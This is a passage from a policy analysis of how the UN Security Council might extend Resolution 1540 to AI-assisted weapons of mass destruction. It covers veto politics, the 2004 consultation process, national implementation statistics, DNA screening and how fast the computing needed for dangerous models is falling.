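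The provisions they disliked could have included the sentence on autonomous weapons, but also the passages on when a hospital loses its legal protection. Those passages are more sensitive for governments that are fighting wars or arming those who are. Under the resolution, an attacker must presume that medical units are protected unless it has sufficient and credible information to the contrary and has then given a warning that went unheeded.

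The vote shows that a sentence on AI need not provoke a veto. However, the sentence is only a request, and it concerns armies and armed groups, not AI developers. Russia's complaint about Denmark also suggests that the choice of sponsor matters. A draft from a government that is arming Ukraine gives Russia a reason to withhold its vote regardless of the draft's contents.

### The narrowest text all five might accept

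A text with a chance of avoiding all five vetoes would contain one binding sentence. No government has proposed this wording:

*Decides* that all States shall ensure that their laws under paragraph 2 of resolution 1540 (2004) apply to any non-State actor that uses an AI system, or knowingly helps another to use one, to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The resolution's other terms would be meant to reassure the permanent members. It would create no new body, set no technical standards and leave peaceful research and trade alone. It would also keep the exclusions for the use of force, interference and states' own weapons programmes.

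Each part of the proposal addresses an objection that one of the five has already raised. The United States would keep control of its own AI policy. China would get action against terrorist misuse without a new barrier to technology. Russia would be considering a text that deals with weapons and does not classify AI models as good or bad. Britain and France would probably want the mandate to do more, but they have little reason to oppose it.

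A permanent member can veto even a text that largely restates existing law. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft by the United States and Japan that reaffirmed the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's rule against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour. The United States had recently accused Russia of developing such a weapon, so Russia saw the draft as aimed at itself. A resolution on private weapons-makers is less likely to be vetoed because it is not aimed at any government, but it would lose that advantage if its sponsor presented it as a criticism of one country's AI companies.

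Critics could fairly call the narrow text empty. Paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 already covers people who use AI, so a country with a sensible law against making nerve agents would not have to change anything. The text would not require anyone to test a model, guard its weights or consider the risks before publishing it. It would also miss the case that worries experts most, in which a developer releases a model in good faith and a stranger later misuses it, because the developer would not have knowingly helped anyone.

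Supporters could reply that the text would have modest benefits. Prosecutors would have a clearer basis for charging people who knowingly help, and the 1540 Committee could ask every government how its law treats such cases and record the answers. But these changes would mostly help to punish people after they have tried something, and committee guidance could achieve much of the same without a vote. The text could even do some harm if governments treated it as proof that they had dealt with the problem.

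Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best candidate for a second, more substantive binding sentence, because it doesn't require agreement on which AI models are dangerous. It also fits Trump's stated interest in biological weapons and his administration's AI plan. China and Russia might still see it as a Western-designed burden on their biotechnology companies. But for the permanent members, customer checks at DNA suppliers would be a smaller concession than control over their leading AI companies.

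### What could change the calculation

An attack is the most obvious event that might bring the five permanent members to agree. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, when no permanent member wanted to be seen obstructing the United States. If a weapon made with substantial help from AI were used against one of the five, the Council might act with similar haste, and the resulting text would probably be broader and worse drafted than one negotiated under less pressure.

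Attacks don't always have this effect. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Resolution 1540 covers the danger of a private group making a chemical weapon, as Aum had, but the Council didn't adopt it until nine years after the attack. The victims' country and the mood among the great powers seem to matter as much as the type of weapon.

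A biological attack could also divide the permanent members. It may take months to tell a deliberate release from an accident or a natural outbreak, and longer to show which AI model, if any, helped. Russia has argued in the Council's cyber debates that these meetings risk becoming an exchange of "unsubstantiated allegations" until states can solve the problem of attribution. In November 2022 it proposed a resolution to investigate its claims about American-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against. Suspicion had already delayed the Council during the COVID-19 pandemic. It did not adopt Resolution 2532 until July 2020, partly because Washington and Beijing disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

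An event less dramatic than an outbreak might do more to bring the five permanent members to agreement. The Khan affair killed nobody, but it showed all five governments that a private network could sell the nuclear technology they were trying to guard. The nearest AI equivalent would be a criminal group stealing a powerful model's weights, or a foiled plot in which investigators recovered the plotters' conversations with a chatbot. Governments could share that sort of evidence more easily than evidence about a disputed outbreak, and they would have time to negotiate.

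An understanding between the United States and China would probably do more to bring the five permanent members to agreement than any Council debate. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was one sentence long and included no means of verification, but it shows that the two governments can agree on AI when the point is narrow and neither loses by it. A similar statement about keeping AI assistance from non-state actors who seek weapons of mass destruction would give Russia less reason to be the only one to oppose a mandate. It would also follow the precedent of 2004, when the five agreed on the text of Resolution 1540 among themselves before the wider Council took it up.

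A change in American law could also make the United States more willing to support a mandate. In 2003 it asked other countries to adopt controls, most of which it already had. If Congress required developers to test for dangerous biological capabilities and protect the weights of models that have them, a Council mandate would extend similar requirements to American companies' foreign competitors. Washington might then see developer controls as a way to keep its companies from being at a disadvantage, although China would have more reason to suspect that motive.

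## Objections to Council lawmaking and how consultation can reduce them

If the five permanent members agreed on an AI text among themselves, as they did in 2004, the other 188 UN members would first see it when it was nearly finished. Many governments consider that an unfair way to make general rules, whatever the Council's legal powers. They object that fifteen states make a rule for the other 178, that five of the fifteen can protect their own interests with a veto, that the 178 never agreed to the particular duty, and that their parliaments cannot reject it.

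### The four premises and the replies

Supporters answer the objection about numbers by citing the UN Charter. In Article 24, member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. The General Assembly also elects ten of the Council's fifteen members. This answer is good for decisions about a particular crisis, which most governments expected when they joined, but less convincing for permanent rules. Algeria, an elected member in 2004, said during the debate on Resolution 1540 that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community. But it supported the resolution as an exception because the threat was serious and no binding rules existed.

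The veto does not exempt a permanent member from a resolution, and Britain said after the 2004 vote on Resolution 1540 that its duties applied equally to all five. But each permanent member can use its veto to keep duties it dislikes out of the text and to block penalties for ignoring the duties that remain. Pakistan's ambassador pointed out that the Council could not enforce the disarmament obligations of its five permanent members, because they could veto any attempt. Supporters could reply only that states had accepted the veto when they joined the UN. The problem would be worse for AI, because the two countries with most of the leading developers both have a veto.

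Cuba and Indonesia argued that states should take on legal obligations only by consent. The sponsors replied that the danger was urgent and that treaties are slow, and they were right about treaties. Russia proposed a convention on nuclear terrorism in 1997, the General Assembly adopted it in April 2005, and it took effect in 2007. Although urgency is a reason to start with a resolution, it is a weak reason to still rely on one 22 years later. New Zealand called the draft of Resolution 1540 a "critical stopgap measure", but no treaty of the same scope has replaced it.

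The sponsors also said that the weapons treaties left a gap because they bind states, not smugglers or terrorists. Pakistan disputed this with some justification, since the chemical and biological conventions already required their members to prohibit private weapons-making. The gap was mainly that some countries had not joined the treaties and that the treaties lacked detailed rules on security and exports. The case for an AI mandate has a similar weakness. Resolution 1540 already covers the criminal prohibitions, so the gap lies mostly in controls on developers, where governments disagree most and their consent matters most.

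A Council mandate lets a parliament decide how to carry out a duty but not whether to accept it, so the usual reply that each state chooses its own laws only partly answers the objection about parliaments. Britain presented the mandate's binding force as an advantage, saying in the debate that a Chapter VII resolution would give states "the increased authority they need" to introduce strong measures at home. Many legislators would object to this, since a government can vote for a rule in New York and then tell its own parliament that the matter is closed. India said it would accept no outside norms on matters within its Parliament's jurisdiction that conflicted with its constitution or national interests. Resolution 1540 mostly required parliaments to ban things that nobody defended. Controls on AI developers would take a larger decision away from parliaments, because many are still deciding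 whether to regulate AI companies at all.

### Five weeks of consultation in 2004

The permanent members held private talks on Resolution 1540 for six months. Everyone else then had five weeks, from 24 March until the vote, to comment on the draft. On 6 April the sponsors met the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries. Two days later Brazil circulated a paper proposing to replace the word "non-proliferation" with language about denying non-state actors access to the weapons. The sponsors discussed the idea but did not adopt it. On 15 April they issued a revised draft, which UN News' *Threats from non-state users of WMDs discussed in UN Security Council* (2004) described as a work in progress. Brazil responded with amendments on 20 April.

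Germany, which held the Council's presidency, convened an open debate on 22 April at the request of Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland. Speakers had four minutes each. The UN Security Council's records of the morning session and of the afternoon session, *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), show that 51 governments spoke, 36 of them from outside the Council. Those 51 were just over a quarter of the UN's members, so Reaching Critical Will's figure of "over a third" is too high.

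Almost every speaker supported the aim, but there were disagreements about the method and the text. Pakistan doubted that the Council had the right to prescribe legislation, and feared that the words "by all means" might later be used to justify force. India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and warned of a shift in power from the General Assembly to the Council. Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked the Council not to rush, and said each government would have to interpret vague definitions slowly and painstakingly.

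The Acronym Institute's *US introduces Draft Resolution on Non-Proliferation into the UN Security Council* (2004) reprints the March draft, so readers can check what changes governments obtained before the vote on 28 April.

| Request | Some of those who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More time for first reports | Thailand, France | Yes: six months instead of 90 days |
| A longer mandate for the committee | Canada, Chile, European Union | Yes: two years instead of six months |
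| Respect for national legislatures in paragraph 2 | Brazil | Yes: "in accordance with their national procedures" |
| No duties from treaties a state has not joined | Pakistan, India | Yes: the wording now refers to parties |
| A prominent commitment to disarmament | Non-Aligned Movement, Brazil, Algeria, Germany | Partly: in the preamble only |
| No use of Chapter VII | Non-Aligned Movement, Pakistan | No |
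| Chapter VII for the first three paragraphs only | Brazil, Algeria | No |
| Clearer definitions | Non-Aligned Movement, Pakistan, India | No: same as in March |
| A call for a treaty to follow | Algeria, Non-Aligned Movement | No |
| Committee seats for states outside the Council | India | No |
| Duties that are only temporary | Egypt, Nigeria, Namibia, Switzerland | No |

The sponsors gave way on deadlines and on wording that worried particular governments. They refused anything that would have made the text less binding or changed who makes and supervises the rules. One change made the resolution stricter. Paragraph 1 of the March draft only called upon states not to support non-state actors seeking the weapons, but in the final text the Council "decided" that states must not do so, according to the United Nations' *Security Council decides all states shall act to prevent proliferation*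 (2004). The meeting records do not show who asked for this change.

The open debate influenced the draft. Speakers on 22 April still objected to the 90-day deadline and the committee's six-month term, and the sponsors changed both within six days. In the same week, they grouped the binding paragraphs together at Pakistan's request, so that governments could see where their duties ended.

Still, a Council vote gave a state more influence over the text than a speech in the debate. Pakistan, a Council member, was the last hold-out, according to Dawn's *UN asks states to restrict WMDs* (2004). It could list eight points on which the revised text reassured it. India had no seat, and its main gain was the treaty wording that Pakistan also wanted. A seat did not guarantee influence, however. Brazil was also a member, and it told the debate that the sponsors had taken up only a few of the proposals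 so far.

Some requests were also incompatible, so more time would not have satisfied everyone. The European Union wanted the resolution to ask all states to promote the weapons treaties, including states that had not joined them. Iran complained that the resolution did not require those states to join. Pakistan and India, both outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, wanted no such requirement, and the resolution did not include one.

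### The objections since 2004

Some states kept objecting after the unanimous vote on Resolution 1540. At a Council debate in 2007, Indonesia again objected to the Council's legislative role, and Cuba objected to what it called the resolution's "deliberately ambiguous provisions". Egypt had complained in 2004 of a trend towards giving the Council legislative powers, and in 2024 it warned again against using the Council as a legislature. The 2024 warning was about norms for cyberspace, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because the General Assembly has its own processes on both subjects.

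In 2023, Brazil cautioned the Council against treating AI too much as a security matter. The choice of forum can affect the rules, because officials who think of a model mainly as a possible weapon will tend to restrict it first and ask about its medical uses later. South Africa made a similar point in 2004, when it warned that controls on dual-use materials could affect hospitals, universities, veterinary clinics and agricultural research centres.

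Many developing countries are mainly concerned about access to technology. In 2004 India said that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries while failing to stop proliferators. The Stimson Center notes that at the Council's AI debate in September 2025, developing countries repeatedly said they feared being left behind. They also have reason to worry that wealthy countries will write standards that ignore their needs. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that most states had had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their futures.

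An AI mandate would also lack the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that gave up nuclear weapons received a promise of disarmament from the nuclear powers and a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Peru reminded the Council of this bargain in 2004. A country with no AI developers would get some protection from an AI mandate, but it would have to pass new laws and might lose access to some open-weight models. Better access to useful AI is the obvious offer to make in return.

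### Does consultation improve compliance?

Several speakers in 2004 said that states would be more likely to implement Resolution 1540 if they accepted it. New Zealand predicted that the resolution would fail without the acceptance of member states. The Philippines said that if the wider membership could feel it owned the effort, "the law on the books will be the law on the ground". This is plausible, since officials are more likely to carry out a rule they understand and helped shape, but the speakers were making a prediction, with little evidence.

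More consultation has not always brought faster reporting. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 in 2001 without an open debate on the draft, and every UN member had sent a first report within about two years. Resolution 1540 was discussed much more widely, but only 129 states had reported after two years. This doesn't show that consultation is useless, because governments responding to Resolution 1373 were reacting to the attacks of September 2001, and most had more to say about terrorism than about weapons materials. A report is also poor evidence that a state enforces its laws.

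Pakistan is a more encouraging case. It won more changes than most states and passed an export control law in September 2004, five months after the vote. However, it was under heavy pressure over the Khan network and had promised better export controls before the resolution passed, so the consultation may have had little to do with the law.

There is better evidence that consultation can improve a text if sponsors listen. Switzerland said in the debate that the reference to appropriate and effective laws was too imprecise. Peru and South Africa warned that without a list of controlled items, states would interpret their duties differently. The sponsors left both problems largely unsolved, and by 2006 some governments had misread their duties, which suggests that the critics had found a real weakness.

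### Open drafting

The sponsors of an AI resolution could publish a draft while the permanent members were still negotiating, and answer each proposal in writing. In 2004 outsiders had to work out from speeches what the sponsors had refused and why. Tripling the five-week consultation would add ten weeks, or less if it overlapped with the private talks. The bigger drawback is that permanent members may find it harder to make concessions in public. For example, China might have found it harder to get the interdiction clause deleted if the United States had already defended it publicly.

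Open drafting would help most with objections that duties are unclear or deadlines unrealistic. It would do less to answer objections about consent, because governments outside the Council would still have no vote. Talks with regional groups would be more useful than another day of four-minute speeches. The Non-Aligned Movement said its meeting with the sponsors of Resolution 1540 had been very useful.

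### A General Assembly resolution first

The General Assembly gives every state a vote, so its prior agreement would do more to establish states' consent than any debate in the Council. Resolution 1540 had some such backing. In 2002 and 2003 the Assembly adopted by consensus two Indian drafts on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and India called the Council's discussion a logical continuation of them. But the Assembly had endorsed only the aim, not the controls the Council later imposed, so its support did little to reduce objections to those controls.

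The Assembly would therefore need to consider the contested part of an AI mandate, such as whether every state should require developers to test if their models could help someone make biological weapons. Broad AI resolutions can pass quickly. The Assembly adopted an American draft on safe AI in March 2024 and a Chinese draft on building AI capacity that July, both by consensus. But a text on restrictions would probably need a full autumn session, which could add close to a year.

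Most states could also vote against developer controls in the Assembly, which would make it much harder for the Council to impose them. Sponsors may see that risk as a reason to avoid the Assembly, but it is also the best argument for consulting it, since the Council would otherwise be imposing rules that most governments might reject.

### An expiry date

An expiry date takes almost no time to negotiate and fits the urgency argument. If the Council is acting because a treaty would take too long, its rule should last only until states have had a fair chance to negotiate one. Algeria asked for a sunset clause for the 1540 Committee, and Nigeria wanted the whole resolution to be temporary, with a negotiated instrument to replace it.

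An expiry date would prevent a permanent member from keeping the duties in force indefinitely by vetoing any attempt to end them, but it would also let a permanent member end them by vetoing their renewal. Governments may also put off difficult legislation if they expect the duty to lapse. Under a three-year limit, a country that needed two years to pass a law would have to enforce it for only one. Five years would be more practical, provided the 1540 Committee still reviewed the technical annex every year.

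### Funded assistance

In Resolution 1540 the Council invited states that were able to help others to do so, but it guaranteed no money. By 2007 Japan and Pakistan thought the Committee had reached the limit of the help it could provide, and South Africa, Peru and El Salvador were among those who said that small states struggled even to submit reports. Such countries would find an AI mandate harder to carry out, since few could hire people able to test a model.

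An assistance fund should be in place before the duties take effect. It could pay for legal drafting, training for officials and shared testing centres. The Council has no budget for this, so sponsors would have to collect voluntary pledges or ask the General Assembly for UN funds. They could collect pledges during the negotiations, so this need not delay a vote. Assistance would not address the lack of consent, but it would reduce the unfairness the Philippines described in 2004, when it noted that a country with nothing to proliferate had the same obligations as countries that make the weapons.

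### A guarantee for peaceful use

The preamble to Resolution 1540 says that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation. Iran wanted the operative part, which carries more weight, to recognise peaceful use as a right. The sponsors only partly agreed. In paragraph 8 the Council calls upon states to renew their commitment to multilateral cooperation, and the final text adds "international cooperation for peaceful purposes" to the aims of that commitment. This is only a request, so it does not guarantee anyone access. An AI resolution could include a binding provision, perhaps after a few more weeks of negotiation, but if it were worded too broadly, a government could use it to excuse any transfer.

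Guaranteeing a procedure for handling requests would be safer than granting a general right to technology. For example, a government that refused to let a foreign vaccine institute receive a model's weights would have to give reasons and consider whether the institute could use the model under supervision on the developer's servers. Supervised use would let the institute do much of its work without receiving the weights. The institute would still depend on a foreign company, so this would only partly address the complaint about unequal access.

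### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a forty-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's experts assess evidence without prescribing policy, and governments and others discuss AI rules in the Dialogue. Neither body can bind states. The Assembly also limited both to the non-military domain, so a sponsor might have to argue that private misuse of biology falls within that domain.

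The panel would be most useful for assessing uplift. Many governments cannot check what American companies or British testers report about dangerous models, and they would trust an assessment by experts from every region more. The assessment would be only as good as the evidence developers let the experts see, and some details would be too dangerous to publish. A new assessment might take a year, though the panel could cover uplift in a regular report if states asked early enough.

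The Dialogue could show which duties developing countries would accept and what they want in return. It is a poor place to negotiate precise wording, and Kratsios's hostility to global AI governance suggests that the United States may give the Dialogue's conclusions little weight. The Center on International Cooperation points out that the Council has no systematic way to use what either body produces. The Council can easily fix this by inviting outside experts to brief it. Security Council Report recommends that the Council work alongside other UN processes on technology and draw on the norms states have already agreed there.

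Much of this work could happen at the same time. A sponsor aiming for a vote in 2028, after the next review of Resolution 1540, could ask for the panel's assessment in early 2027, go to the General Assembly that autumn and publish a draft around the end of the year. Since a sponsor relying on the review would probably have to wait until 2028 anyway, the consultation would add little delay. If an attack or the theft of a model forced the Council to act within weeks, most of these steps would have to wait. An expiry date would then matter more, because it would require the Council to justify the rule again to governments that had no chance to comment the first time.

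## From instant legal duty to slow national implementation

A Chapter VII resolution binds every UN member on the day the Council adopts it, whatever consultation comes first. Resolution 1540 did this on 28 April 2004, seven months after President Bush asked for it. Weapons treaties take much longer. Negotiators in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s, but it opened for signature only in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Fifty years after it opened, it had 184 parties, and 13 states had still not joined (Feakes 2022, *Remarks by Daniel Feakes, Chief, BWC Implementation Support Unit*).

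This head start matters less than it seems, because the resolution and the treaties all depend on national laws, which parliaments pass at their own pace. CBW Events (2022) noted that many parties to the Biological Weapons Convention still had incomplete national measures. Slow implementation is therefore a problem for treaties as well as Council mandates.

### The 1540 matrix

The 1540 Committee has tracked national laws since 2005 with a matrix, a long table for each UN member that the Group of Experts fills in. According to the Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the experts work mainly from national reports and add other official information, including what governments have told other international organisations. The reports vary a great deal because the Committee's *Guidelines for Reporting* leave their format and contents to each state. The experts prepare a matrix even for governments that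 have never reported. Each state comments on its draft, and the Committee then approves the final version and publishes it if the state consents.

Each cell covers a small part of one duty, such as whether national law forbids a private person to possess a biological weapon. Another cell records whether the state can punish a violation. There are four possible entries:

- "X" means the Committee has found evidence of a relevant measure;
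- "?" means the law that the state cited may be incomplete or beside the point;
- "NA" means the duty does not apply, because the state has specified in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities;
- a blank means there is too little information for an "X" or a "?".

An "X" does not mean the state has fully met its obligation, and the Committee says the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance. A country could receive an "X" for an old statute that no prosecutor has ever used. A blank does not prove that a country has no relevant law. The reliability of governments' reports about themselves is a separate problem.

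The totals also change when the experts change how they read a law. The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) explains that some of the "new" measures it counted came from laws passed before 2010 that were missing from the previous matrices. Other measures dropped out of the count, though not necessarily because a parliament had repealed them. A change of a few states between reviews is therefore weak evidence of progress or decline.

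*1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes a forum in Manila in March 2026 where officials who work with these controls said that licensing procedures and control lists alone could no longer measure how well a country controls sensitive trade. They said AI, semiconductors and biotechnology were straining these systems.

An AI mandate would need new cells in the Committee's matrices, and the Committee has approved revised templates only in 2013 and 2017. It has begun updating the matrices for the 2027 review and invited governments to send information by the end of May 2026. Unless the Committee ran a separate exercise, the first full set of AI data might not be available until the following review, due by 2032.

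### What the figures show

According to the 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to Security Council resolution 1540 (2004)* (2011), at least 140 states had adopted laws to prohibit the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, up from 65 in 2006. The same report found that only 112 states had banned making biological weapons, so not all 140 had banned everything the resolution covers.

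The matrices show an average of 93 recorded measures per state in 2008, 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. The 2016 average was 48 per cent of the 332 possible measures, twelve years after the resolution was adopted. The Committee describes the change since 2011 as an increase of about 7 per cent, but that figure is in percentage points; the number of measures rose by nearly a fifth.

The table shows how many states had each type of law, according to the Committee's two reports.

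| Legal measure | Weapon type | 2008 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on making the weapon | Nuclear | 97 | 115 | 146 |
| Ban on making the weapon | Chemical | 105 | 135 | 161 |
| Ban on making the weapon | Biological | 86 | 112 | 129 |
| Security for stored materials | Nuclear | 73 | 88 | 104 |
| Security for stored materials | Chemical | 69 | 81 | 76 |
| Security for stored materials | Biological | 60 | 68 | 55 |
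| Physical protection of materials | Nuclear | 61 | 74 | 94 |
| Physical protection of materials | Chemical | 37 | 53 | 55 |
| Physical protection of materials | Biological | 39 | 46 | 50 |

States have adopted criminal bans faster than the resolution's other measures. By 2016 the Committee had recorded 66 per cent of the possible measures for bans under paragraph 2, but only 42 per cent for accounting for and securing materials and 43 per cent for border and export controls. A state can pass a ban with a single statute, but it needs inspectors, licences and money for years to keep laboratories secure.

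Biological controls are the weakest. In 2016, governments had 62 per cent of the possible prohibitions on biological weapons in place, but only 27 per cent of the measures to account for and secure biological materials, compared with 53 per cent for nuclear materials. The 27 per cent figure was a point lower than in 2011, which the 1540 Committee attributed to a stricter reading of the laws. Even the simplest prohibitions had gaps. A background paper by the Committee (2016) found that only 116 of 193 states specifically banned non-state actors from possessing a biological weapon.

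Implementation has improved somewhat since then. According to figures prepared for the 2022 review and quoted by Feakes, governments had 50 per cent of all possible biological measures in place, compared with 58 per cent for chemical weapons and 61 per cent for nuclear. The biological figure was up from 42 per cent in 2016. At that rate, it would reach 100 per cent around 2060. Full implementation may not be the right target, since some measures matter little in some countries, but the pace is very slow for a duty that took effect in 2004.

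By 2016, 161 states had banned making chemical weapons, but only 129 had banned making biological ones. Resolution 1540 imposes the same duties for both, so it can't explain the gap, which suggests that treaties led to much of the legislation. Both treaties require their members to pass such bans, but the chemical weapons treaty has a large organisation that inspects facilities and helps governments write laws, while the biological weapons treaty has only a small support unit. Differences between the two industries may also explain part of the gap.

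The resolution achieved less where states had no existing treaty to build on. The main nuclear treaties don't cover delivery systems, and in 2016 only 41 states had a law to keep nuclear delivery systems from non-state actors, one more than in 2011. The closest parallel to an AI model is probably the technology, rather than the goods, on national control lists. The number of states that listed technology related to biological weapons rose from 67 to 70 over the same five years. AI has no treaty either, so these figures are a better guide to what an AI mandate would achieve than the much higher ones for chemical weapons.

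States appear to have done far better at reporting than at legislating. By March 2026, they had submitted 185 first reports and named 157 points of contact, according to Security Council Report. But no first report has arrived since Mozambique submitted its own during the 2021–22 review, according to a United Nations summary.

### Why the laws come late

Many governments lack the people to do the work. In 2016 Western states had 85 per cent of the possible measures in place and African states 28 per cent. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that smaller administrations face complex and overlapping requirements from treaties, UN resolutions and export control groups. The resolution gives all its duties equal weight, and the Committee has not developed a way to assess which risks are greatest in a given country. Officials therefore tend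 to start with whatever their government already cares about or can get help with. In 2020 the Stimson Center surveyed 105 of the governments' points of contact for the resolution and received 34 replies, many from people who were unclear about their role.

Outside help has been slow to arrive. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation (1540 Committee)* (2016) counted 14 requests for assistance over five years and 45 offers in response, very few of which had led to assistance through the Committee. Some countries received help that nobody reported to the Committee. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical guide for governments. The Committee approved its first one, on export controls, in September 2025, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). An AI guide that took fourteen years would be out of date by the time it was approved.

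Some governments also see little reason to hurry. In the 2016 review, the regions that used nuclear energy least had the fewest controls on nuclear materials, and some Council members worried about putting an undue burden on small countries that posed no risk. Assigning scarce officials to other work is sensible up to a point, but smugglers can choose a country precisely because it has had no reason to pass controls. A. Q. Khan's network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, although neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had a nuclear weapons programme.

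Reporting also fell off quickly. By April 2016 the Committee had received 430 reports from 176 states, 63 of which had reported only once. Governments sent 331 of those reports in about the first four years, but only 19 from 2009 until late April 2011. Officials who must answer several UN committees may well have tired of reporting, although some probably had nothing new to say. The Council set no penalty for delay, whereas countries that neglect FATF's standards risk a public listing that can make banks wary of them.

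Legislation takes time even when a government wants it. Malaysia had strong reasons to act after the Khan affair but did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. UNODA reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations had export control laws in 2026, 22 years after the Council made such controls compulsory.

Costa Rica was still drafting its first national action plan for the resolution in April 2026, which is more surprising because its ambassador chaired the 1540 Committee in 2008 and 2009. More than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions attended the second workshop on the plan, eight months after the first. The plan is voluntary, and not having one does not show that Costa Rica lacks the laws the resolution requires. But the number of institutions involved suggests how much coordination the resolution takes, and an AI mandate would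 also involve a digital ministry, a science funder and probably a data protection authority.

Direct contact seems to help implementation. Recorded measures in Africa rose by ten percentage points between 2011 and 2016, when the Committee was working more closely with the African Union. States that took part in events on the resolution also tended to implement more of it. But governments that already cared about the resolution were more likely to attend, so the events may account for only part of the difference.

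### How much universality matters for AI

The main attraction of a Council mandate is that it leaves no country out. A simple calculation shows how hard this is to achieve in practice. Suppose that each country independently has a probability *p* of having adequate controls. The chance that none of *n* countries has a gap is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*^*n*. For all 193 UN members at 99 per cent each, it is

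0.99^193 ≈ 0.14, or about 14 per cent.

If each of the 193 countries were 99 per cent reliable, about two would have a gap on average. With only five countries, the chance of no gap would be 0.99^5, or about 95 per cent. For the same chance with all 193, each would need to be about 99.97 per cent reliable.

Neighbouring countries copy each other's laws and attend the same training, so their gaps tend to cluster. For the same average reliability, the chance of having no gaps is therefore higher than the 14 per cent calculated for independent states. But 99 per cent reliability is far too generous an assumption, since only 50 states had a law on the physical protection of biological materials in 2016. A universal mandate is likely to leave dozens of gaps for many years.

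Whether those gaps ruin the mandate depends on how easily a would-be attacker can move to a country that has them. If moving is free and goes unnoticed, raising the number of well-regulated countries from 60 to 120 does almost nothing, because the attacker can pick one of the rest. Each additional country does help if moving costs money or attracts attention.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can't easily relocate because they need huge data centres, a lot of electricity and scarce staff. Most are in the United States or China, and a government would notice one leaving. For the duties to test these models and guard their weights, an agreement among about five countries would achieve most of what a universal mandate could, and probably sooner. Including the other 188 UN members would mainly protect against a company building its next data centre somewhere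 with weaker rules.

This advantage will shrink as training gets cheaper. If companies in twenty countries could build a dangerous model, the same 99 per cent reliability in each country would give only an 82 per cent chance of no gap. Specialised biological models have probably reached that stage already, because a university can train some of them.

Open-weight models are the opposite case, because one publisher in one country can make a model available to anyone in the other 192. A thief can also post stolen weights from anywhere, and a small team can remove the safeguards from a published model and release the result. Universal rules are valuable here, but only if they take effect before the first release, because a law passed afterwards in another country achieves very little.

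Cloud access, in which people use a model over the internet without holding its weights, falls between these cases. A developer that keeps its weights private can check all its users, including foreign ones, so its home country's law can affect users abroad. But any company with enough chips can host somebody else's open-weight model without checking users, and customers can use it from another country. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so there are many more possible hosts than frontier developers.

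A customer who is refused synthetic DNA in one country can also order it from another, but with more difficulty. Unless the customer owns a desktop DNA printer, the order leaves a payment record and arrives as a parcel that passes through customs. A country with good controls can therefore protect itself to some extent against a neighbour with weak ones, which it can't do with a download. Partial coverage is worth having because each additional country that screens orders makes an attacker's search for a supplier longer and riskier.

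This makes DNA screening the best use of a universal mandate. It is also where Resolution 1540's record is most worrying, because governments have done least on biological materials, and a sponsor would be asking them to make the fastest progress in this area.

### Laws that take years and models that take months

In 2004, Resolution 1540 ordered states to ban making biological weapons. It took four to seven years, until some time between 2008 and 2011, for more than half of the UN's 193 members to have such a ban. The ban was about the easiest of the resolution's duties, and nobody opposed it.

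The computing needed to reach a given capability can fall sharply over such a period. At the threefold yearly fall that Epoch AI's estimate suggests, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP on the day of the vote would need about 4.6 × 10^22 after seven years, roughly 2,200 times less. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at typical efficiency could do that much computing in roughly 32,000 hours, and renting it for that time would cost less than $100,000 at 2025 prices. The trend may well slow before then, and a developer would still need suitable data and expertise. But even at half the speed on a logarithmic scale, the computing needed would fall about 47-fold in seven years.

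On the 2004 timetable, many governments would pass rules for a few large companies just as universities and small firms became able to build the same models. The proposed expiry date would make this worse, because under a three-year limit the controls on developers would lapse before half of the world's parliaments had acted. Even five years might not be enough.

A sponsor could reduce the lag by giving countries different deadlines. The few with frontier developers could have one year to require those developers to test models and secure their weights, and those with DNA suppliers could have one year to require screening. In its 2016 review, the 1540 Committee already considered taking account of what each country makes and exports when assessing its controls. Governments with neither industry could first pass a short law that lets a ministry issue AI regulations. The ministry could then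 adopt or update controls in months if a developer, a cloud host or a DNA supplier set up there.

The short law would need a model text in several languages before the vote. Non-governmental groups have written such texts for Resolution 1540, and the Stimson Center found that sharing them helped governments agree on what "appropriate" and "effective" mean. But a ministry with the power to make rules still needs someone who understands AI to write them, and many countries would have to borrow an expert from abroad.

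## The Counter-Terrorism Committee as a model for reviewing states

Once a government has AI rules, someone has to check whether officials apply them. The 1540 Committee's experts mostly work from documents, but the Council's counter-terrorism staff also visit countries and talk to the people who run their borders, courts and banks. These visits are the best working example of the Council reviewing national laws, but they are slow and mostly secret, and governments can decline them.

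### From written reports to visits

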